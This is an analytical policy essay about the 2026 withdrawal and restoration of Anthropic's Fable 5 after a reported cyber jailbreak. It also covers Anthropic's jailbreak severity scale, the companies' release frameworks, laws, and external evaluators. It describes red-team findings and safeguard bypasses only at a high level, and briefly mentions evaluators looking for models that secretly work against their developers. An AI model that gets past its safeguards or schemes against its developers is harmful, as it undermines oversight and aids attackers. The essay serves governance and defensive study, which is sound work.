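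On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that their talks had made "significant progress". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had built a new classifier against the Amazon technique. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, having been offline for almost 19 days after three days of public release. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

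### Two accounts of the same report

When CNAS published its analysis on 26 June, the two sides still described the jailbreak differently. The administration cited a report from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only "verbal evidence". CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model too, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the flaw and disable access. Anthropic's later account mentions only Amazon's researchers.

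Officials had good reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards. An official who hears that someone got past those safeguards within three days can't tell at first whether the gap is small or large. But the order was poorly suited to the problem. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. The order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was weak evidence about the risk from those partners.

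Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. It tried to reproduce the results on weaker models and found that many, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI), could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one vulnerability. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

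If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept almost nothing from attackers. But the weaker models may have been much less reliable. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, Opus 4.8 also wrote working exploits, but only about a tenth as often as Mythos 5. Anthropic gives no success rates for its comparison with the Amazon report, and doesn't describe how much help the weaker models got, such as whether its staff pointed them to the faulty part of the code.

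The comparison also covers only the results Amazon's researchers obtained, and their technique may be capable of more. Suppose they tried it on a few programs with fairly obvious flaws. Weaker models would find those flaws too, but the same prompts might have led Fable 5 to much subtler ones in better-defended software. To rule this out, someone would have to run the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such ability, so it may have run this test, but its post describes only the tests on weaker models.

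Outside opinion leans towards Anthropic's view, though few outsiders have seen the evidence. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article by a security practitioner, accepts the comparison with weaker models. It also cites Katie Moussouris, a security expert who said on a podcast that she had reviewed parts of the Amazon report, and appears to count her among those who agree.

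Anthropic reports that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the department, which had restricted the model while the old safeguards were in place, but strong safeguards can still have a weakness, and CAISI may have formed its view only after the restriction order. The quote is Anthropic's paraphrase, and Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts the researchers made or whether any succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a report from CAISI itself would. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the new classifier's block rate, but Anthropic does not claim this. Better independent support came in July, when FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the redeployed model, as it reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

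### What the fix cost

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The company says the model may still give information in a very small share of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, and an attacker who varies it may do better.

The drawback was more false positives, or harmless requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic expected them mainly in routine coding and debugging, but did not estimate how many there would be. Because attacks are so rare, even a small increase can affect many people. Suppose 100 out of a million coding requests use the Amazon technique, and the new classifier stops 99 of them but also blocks an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests. It would then block about 5,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 50 for every attack it stopped. If only ten requests in a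 million used the technique, the ratio would be about 500 to one.

Such a ratio can be acceptable when a single attack would be catastrophic. It is harder to defend here because, by Anthropic's account, the attackers could have got the same help from several other models. The harm to each blocked user is limited, because Opus 4.8 answers instead. But that user has paid for a better model, and Anthropic later found that handing coding work to Opus 4.8 made users more vulnerable to prompt injection.

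False positives also affect professional security researchers. The Resilient Cyber article reports that when its author asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, the classifier passed the request to Opus 4.8. It adds that many practitioners complain of losing help with legitimate defensive work.

Some of these errors are hard to avoid because of where Anthropic wants to draw the line. In its post on the safeguards, Anthropic says it aims to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find. It wants to allow the rest because knowing about those flaws helps defenders more than attackers, in its view. But nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find before someone has found it. Two programmers may ask the same question about different pieces of code, one with an obvious mistake and the other with a flaw that experts have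 missed for years. A classifier that has to decide early will sometimes block the first programmer to stop the second.

A wide safety margin also creates more things to jailbreak. With a narrower margin, Fable 5 might have answered the Amazon researchers' questions, leaving no jailbreak to report. A cautious developer can therefore have more reported jailbreaks than a careless one, even if its product is safer. The relaxed policy that Anthropic adopted for Fable 5.1 in September permits work close to what caused the trouble in June.

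### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

CNAS and Anthropic agree that people will keep finding jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If the existence of a jailbreak alone justified withdrawing a model, every model would have to be withdrawn. Governments and developers therefore need to know how serious a particular jailbreak is.

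In early July, Anthropic published the draft of its severity scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It borrows the idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Common tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts |
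| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does the technique work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work lies between knowing the technique and having a working attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

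Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at handling language models. A jailbreak might produce exploits that impress a professional hacker but take weeks of clever prompting to reproduce. It would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. A short text that anyone can paste in, but that only produces advice found in a beginner's textbook, would score the opposite way.

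The quality of the output counts towards capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports 40 possible vulnerabilities and only two are real, Anthropic lowers the score because the attacker still needs enough expertise to pick out the two.

The scorer adds up the points to get a level: none or "informational" (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or public the technique is. The levels are meant to rise exponentially, each several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant four, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one (4 × 4 × 4). Readers therefore learn very little from a card that reports five jailbreaks without their levels.

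Anthropic can raise the computed level when the formula seems to understate the danger, but can't lower it. It may raise the level, for example, when a jailbreak will take a long time to fix, becomes much worse in combination with another open flaw, or produces a single output dangerous enough to require a response by itself.

### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a score depends on its date. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into a huge number of programs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on affected servers.

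If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, the capability gain would have been very large, because the attacker would have had a way into servers all over the world that no defender knew about. Anthropic assumes for this example that no other tool or model could have found the vulnerability at the time.

The scores on the other axes would depend on the technique. If the technique had found only this flaw, it would score zero for breadth, and if its discoverer had told only the developer, it would also score zero for discoverability. The total could then look modest even though the flaw was one of the most dangerous in years. Scores can be raised, however, and one of Anthropic's examples of a reason to do so is a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, even when the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

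If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. The scoring stops there and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model did the same thing at the earlier date. According to IT Brief New Zealand's summary, a technique is severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available, or materially cuts the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires.

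By this principle, the Amazon jailbreak would be at or near the bottom of the scale, because several weaker models could produce the same output in Anthropic's tests. But the principle also refers to time and resources. If Fable 5 found the vulnerabilities at the first attempt and Haiku 4.5 needed 50 attempts, the jailbreak saved the attacker time or resources, and a score of exactly zero would be too low.

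The scale also makes the responses in June look rather backwards. The jailbreak that UK AISI found before the launch was probably broader than Amazon's, yet Anthropic still released the model, and it was Amazon's narrower finding that led to the model's withdrawal. UK AISI's technique would score low on discoverability because it took experts to build and they kept it private, but that alone seems unlikely to make it the less serious of the two.

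### When the comparison moves

Measuring capability gain against current tools works well for Log4Shell because defenders caught up along with attackers. Defenders know about the flaw, scan for it and have had years to install the patch, so the danger has fallen along with the score.

The score stops matching the danger when rival models improve. Suppose a jailbroken model can find a kind of flaw in hospital software that no other model can, so the jailbreak scores high. Six months later, three competitors release models that can find the same flaws, and the score drops to zero, although the hospitals haven't fixed any of them. Blocking this jailbreak would now achieve less, since attackers have other options. But the total danger has grown, and a low score could easily give the impression that it has shrunk.

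Small steps can add up in the same way. If every new model, once jailbroken, makes attackers 10% more productive than the best model already available, each jailbreak looks minor. After ten releases, attackers are about 2.6 times as productive (1.1^10), though no single jailbreak was rated as serious. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "risk creep" and discusses it for risk assessment in general. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would capture the total increase, but the report notes that this could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It leaves open which baseline to use.

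A moving baseline also makes one company's score depend on another's carelessness. If a competitor releases a capable model with poor safeguards, the help it gives becomes "widely available", and jailbreaks of every other model get lower severity scores. A developer could solve most of this problem by publishing two scores, one measured against current tools and one against the tools available on a fixed date, such as January 2026. The first would help the company decide how urgently to repair a flaw, and the second would help a government see how much the whole field had changed.

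Scores can also rise over time. If a secret technique leaks, its discoverability score goes from zero to the maximum, even though the technique and the model haven't changed. A severity level in a card therefore holds only as of its date, and readers should look for the list of tools and models the scorer used for comparison.

### Who does the scoring

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low grades, because a high one can delay a launch or, after June 2026, bring in the Commerce Department. The rule that nobody may lower a computed score helps by preventing the company from playing down a bad result afterwards. But the points on each axis, which determine the score, already reflect the company's judgement.

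Capability gain needs the most scrutiny because a zero there ends the scoring. To justify a zero, the developer has to show that existing tools can do what the jailbroken model did, and it chooses which tools to try, how to prompt them and how often they must succeed. In the Amazon case, Anthropic made all those choices itself while its most important product was offline. This doesn't mean the result is wrong. Anthropic could make it easy to check by publishing the prompts and success rates, or by giving them to a tester who could publish a verdict.

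Outside researchers already complain about how developers treat their findings. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* draws on experience at FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Gleave writes that the companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set the timetable for updates on their own and don't guarantee that they will act. With a common scale, the two sides would at least be arguing about a finding's rating on a particular axis, which evidence can settle more easily than whether the finding is "severe".

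CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), run a permanent process to collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them along with variants, test them on models from across the industry and rate them. Testing variants would address the main weakness in Anthropic's comparison by showing what a technique can do beyond the examples in the original report.

CNAS also suggests different axes. Universality and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth and discoverability, and "unlocks", the danger of the content obtained, is close to capability gain. The new axis is depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long agentic task. Anthropic's draft should have a separate axis for this, which it currently lacks, because an attacker gains much more from a completed task than from a single answer.

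Under the CNAS plan, a jailbreak's rating would determine the response. From mildest to most severe, the responses are a patch, broader corrections to the safeguards, limiting access to verified users, and ending public access. In June, the government's first public measure was an order that led to the end of public access within hours. Officials might have chosen a milder measure if they had been able to test the Amazon technique on other models first.

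Government scoring has its own bias, however. CAISI's parent department had already taken an unprecedented step in response to the jailbreak, so CAISI would have had a reason to rate it as serious, just as the developer had a reason to rate it as not serious. An outside body that neither sells models nor issues export controls would be more credible than CAISI or the developer, if it could get enough access.

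### Lessons from software flaws

Resilient Cyber welcomes Anthropic's draft as a start but expects it to repeat some of CVSS's history. For years, US federal agencies relied largely on CVSS scores to decide how quickly to fix software flaws. The article cites research which found that choosing flaws by score alone was no better than choosing at random, because many flaws with high scores are never exploited. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced the CVSS-based rules with a decision procedure that considers other facts, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed.

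The CJS axes don't directly include active exploitation either. It appears in Anthropic's example of the most severe kind of jailbreak, one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. The company promises to start deploying mitigations for that class as soon as it confirms the severity. The example sets a very high bar, because a jailbreak that gave thousands of people the means to attack a power grid would be an emergency before anyone used it.

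Resilient Cyber also criticises the omission of where the model is running. The same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. The criticism is fair for customers, who know what they have connected the model to. It matters less for a release decision, because a developer that sells the same model to everyone should assume that some customers will give it a lot of power, and score the jailbreak accordingly. Resilient Cyber doubts that most customers will adjust the score themselves, since few did with CVSS.

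The article favours a scale that no developer owns, preferably the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The system had reached version 0.8 and also covers problems other than jailbreaks, such as poisoned training data. The author is a founding member of the project and admits to bias. The founders also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as NIST, the NSA and a large bank, so no single group could easily bend the scores in its own favour. The project's breadth may be a drawback, because a scale that has to fit both poisoned data and jailbreaks may describe neither very precisely.

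By the autumn, Anthropic was using severity levels in its own cards, beginning with the claim that testers had found no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1. The idea then spread beyond the original partners. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system, modelled on CVSS, that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria overlap heavily with Anthropic's.

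The Forum's members would be grading models they build, so its proposal leaves the conflict of interest in place. But it brings in OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named among its partners in June. If both companies adopt the system and score against the same list of existing tools, readers could for the first time compare the severity of jailbreaks reported in OpenAI's and Anthropic's model cards.

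## What company frameworks and laws require before release

At the large developers, it is mainly the company's own executives who decide whether a jailbreak, once graded for severity, is a good enough reason to hold a model back. Most developers have published rules for making this decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that recur in these documents, including conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight. METR adds that each policy is distinct. The differences affect how much influence a bad red-teaming result can have.

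### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, the same condition applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

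GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so it is the best example of what "sufficiently" means in practice. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from getting either kind of help.

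OpenAI did not say what refusal rate it required to meet the "robustly" standard for release, only that GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests. Its release decisions suggest that no single jailbreak result automatically blocks a launch. It released GPT-5.5 although UK AISI had not been able to confirm that a universal jailbreak was fixed, and it released Astra although the model was easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. The Safety Advisory Group weighs jailbreak results as evidence, and outsiders can't work out the release decision from those results alone.

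OpenAI's process can still delay a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had often asked for more data before a final review. The coalition writes that the committee can also halt a release. That power makes the committee the strongest check on OpenAI's executives, but outside testers would have to persuade the committee to use it.

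In November 2026, OpenAI described a review at each step from research to employee use to public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass each review before moving on, and OpenAI has delayed some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because they did not yet meet its standards. Jailbreaks matter most at the last step, because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* puts protection against misuse at scale under external deployment, while the earlier steps focus on containing the model and monitoring its behaviour. Outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse, but EconoTimes mentions no test result that would automatically stop a release.

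OpenAI also wants to build safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a developer claims that criminals can't use its public model to carry out a complete attack on a company's network. It might support this by claiming that classifiers interrupt the attack before it is finished and that account monitoring catches anyone who keeps trying. If a tester completes an attack, the claim about classifiers is false. The developer has to repair the classifiers and test them again, or show that monitoring is enough without them. A developer can skip that step much more easily if it has made only a general finding that the risk is "sufficiently minimized".

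OpenAI has begun with training rather than release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misaligned behaviour during training. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework that would codify them. The phrase "safety case" in an OpenAI document therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the company has made one about jailbreaks of the released product.

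The underlying rules may change too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original Preparedness Framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. OpenAI nevertheless used the framework's "sufficiently minimize" standard when it approved Astra.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, leaves the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with deployment.

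The policy addresses jailbreaks mainly in connection with chemical and biological weapons. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as its first-generation Constitutional Classifiers. It also commits to red-teaming and bug bounties. The robustness commitment is the closest the policy comes to naming a result that would block a release, because weaker classifiers would break it. However, the policy includes no test for comparing the old classifiers with the new ones, so Anthropic has to judge for itself whether it has kept the commitment.

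Anthropic also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry. Developers of these models should make a strong case that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Models that could replace the scarce experts needed to create new weapons should meet a higher standard, under which even a well-funded team would be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably. Anthropic itself expects to meet the first standard but does not guarantee it. For the second, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

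Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although the best-known jailbreaks of Fable 5 were all in cybersecurity. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California law. Anthropic says this framework describes how it assesses and mitigates cyber offence, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The framework includes a tiered system for evaluating what models can do. It is the best place to start when checking whether a cyber jailbreak broke one of Anthropic's rules, even though the Responsible Scaling Policy is far better known.

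Anthropic expected Fable 5's cyber classifiers to withstand several days of attack by top experts. It launched the model even though UK AISI had got some answers within hours, so the expectation was not a condition of release. Anthropic could have made it one by committing to delay the release if experts got answers sooner than expected.

Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy were firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argues that if one company pauses while less careful competitors continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may be less safe. The argument has some force, but under the new policy a missing safeguard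 no longer means that Anthropic has to stop. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

The policy's main product is the Risk Report, which explains why Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months rather than with every model. Between reports, a new model gets its own analysis only if it is significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly. So for many launches, the model card is the only new document with jailbreak results.

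Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, normally hear about a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. The board and the Trust must also approve it if a major role in the decision is played by a "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models exist anyway. Anthropic made a similar argument about the Amazon jailbreak when it showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

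Outside reviewers have less power. Anthropic must commission a full external review only when a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive up to 37 days after the board has the report, when the model may already be on sale. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but doesn't yet require this.

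The reviewers can't block a release, but their independence is better protected than a hired red team's. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or get all their revenue from Anthropic and similar companies. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. Roughly once a year, a separate third-party review examines whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were good.

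### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to making a safety case a condition of release. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, Google makes it generally available only after one of the company's own governance bodies has found the safety case adequate. The case includes tests of how well the safeguards resist misuse, but the framework sets no threshold for how many successful jailbreaks would make it inadequate.

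xAI set an unusually clear limit in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. To deploy a model, it required an answer rate below one in 20 on requests that the model should refuse. A figure like this is useful because anyone can see whether the company has met it. But it depends entirely on the requests and on how hard the tester tries. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so if that model met the limit, xAI must have measured the answer rate against much weaker attacks.

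Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 bases release decisions on the harm a model could enable. Meta would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios it tracks, unless it could first reduce the risk to a moderate level. If a model could uniquely enable such a scenario, Meta would stop developing it. A jailbreak would matter if it showed that the safeguards had not reduced the risk enough, and Meta's leaders would make that judgement. None of the three companies gives an outside tester the right to block or delay a release.

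### What the law requires

A law can require a developer to test a model, report to a regulator or publish information, and a developer can have one of these duties without the others. For example, it may have to run a test whose result the public never sees, or publish a summary of tests that no law required.

| Law or order | Testing | Reporting to government | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Required, including adversarial tests; signatories of the code normally also need outside evaluators | A safety report on each model; serious incidents | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk |
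| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Critical incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Incidents within 72 hours | Much as in California |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary early access to models | No duty |

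The European rules on outside testing are the strictest. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, but lets them use their own staff. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, also requires independent external evaluators. It allows exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

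Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office their report on a model and any reports from the outside evaluators. If there were none, they have to explain why. The public may get only a summary, so a test described in half a sentence in a card may take up many pages in the AI Office's files. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which no outside tester can do.

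Developers still decide for themselves how much risk to accept. METR (2025) wrote an example company safety framework, based mainly on the code's safety chapter, that goes from identifying and analysing risks to deciding which are acceptable. It has placeholder sections for the developer to fill in, so two companies could follow it and reach different decisions about the same jailbreak.

California's law, SB 53, followed a failed attempt at stricter rules. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and set up a working group to design a policy for frontier models. The state senate later passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, says its main provisions require large developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it or face fines, release a report on catastrophic risks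 before deploying a powerful new model, and protect whistleblowers.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to have outsiders test their models. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and its report on a new model must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could probably comply by stating truthfully that no outsider was involved, provided its framework didn't promise outside testing. The law also doesn't require the developer to name the testers, report how many attempts they made or publish their reservations.

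The duty to report incidents is also unlikely to cover most red-teaming results. The law defines critical incidents largely as harm or loss of control that has already occurred. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 took place in a test and harmed nobody, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report it to California.

Enforcement is another weakness. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a memo from a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The attorney general might investigate after a publicized jailbreak, but would be less likely to notice that a developer had failed to test.

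New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after the state revised it to follow California's law closely. GovAI notes that company frameworks such as Anthropic's served as a foundation for both state laws and the EU's. As a result, where a US law mainly binds companies to their own promises, a company that promises less has less to comply with. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written separate documents for their legal duties, and a lawyer looking for a broken promise would check those rather than the better-known safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under the Californian and European laws, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers readers to its compliance frameworks for the legal requirements.

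A federal executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review of up to 30 days for the most capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls instead, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Developers therefore have a strong reason to cooperate with the review, even though it is voluntary.

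The Center for American Progress, a think tank, writes that the administration reportedly finished the framework for the review in early August but declined to publish it. In a letter of 9 September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked President Trump to publish it. Until the framework is public, people outside government can't check whether the review includes attempts to jailbreak the safeguards, or what result would lead officials to object.

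In its post on redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic voluntarily promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. If other developers did the same, it would help prevent another release with an unverified fix, like that of GPT-5.5. But Anthropic can withdraw these promises, and it argues that strong regulation should make such rules binding on every frontier developer.

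### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

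OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its rules include periods for responsible disclosure before publication and a procedure for resolving disputes. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo, which has six people working at OpenAI for four months and plans two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and how far readers can still check them.

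A different rule governs what Apollo learns by talking to employees. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or a misunderstood remark, but an employee could also tell Apollo about a real problem that Apollo can't report because it can't prove it and OpenAI won't confirm it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse often.

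OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so they will tell readers little about jailbreaks by the public. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. OpenAI announced the agreements one day before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which also limits what the assessments can contribute to recent decisions.

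OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but still welcomes the programme because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. Both points seem right. Even with limited access, evaluators who can inspect training data and monitoring records can find problems that someone with an ordinary account would miss. Neither company has announced that its evaluators can stop a release.

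OpenAI presents its programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed this voluntary agreement. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and stronger internal controls.

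The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on 31 December and release a new model in January before the auditor has examined anything.

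## How much weight the results should carry in a release decision

Neither the law nor company rules settle what a developer should do when outside testers break a model's safeguards shortly before launch. Some people think a universal jailbreak should block the release until someone independent has confirmed the fix. Others treat it as one piece of evidence among several. A developer could also release the model anyway and use the outside results to decide which users get which abilities.

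### Verifying the fix first

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), by Shakeel Hashim, comes closest to the first view. It was written in the week of the launch. GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had withheld Mythos, a model of similar ability, from the public, while OpenAI relied on safeguards that UK AISI had broken and could not recheck. Hashim objects that outsiders had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe, and argues that no developer should make such a release decision alone. The article does not claim that the model was dangerous.

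Hashim doesn't state a rule, but an obvious one would forbid public release until every known universal jailbreak has an independently verified fix. The threat is real enough to justify some delay. Gleave and co-author Rich Barton-Cooper cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

Mowshowitz argues in *GPT 5.5* against expecting too much from a verified fix, because if UK AISI needed six hours the first time, equally skilled people would probably need only modestly more after the repair. This is right about experts, but a fix also protects against people who could use the original technique but couldn't invent a new one, and a retest shows whether the fix works at all. A verified fix is therefore a sensible minimum condition for release, but weak evidence that the safeguards are strong.

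### Would a veto stop every release?

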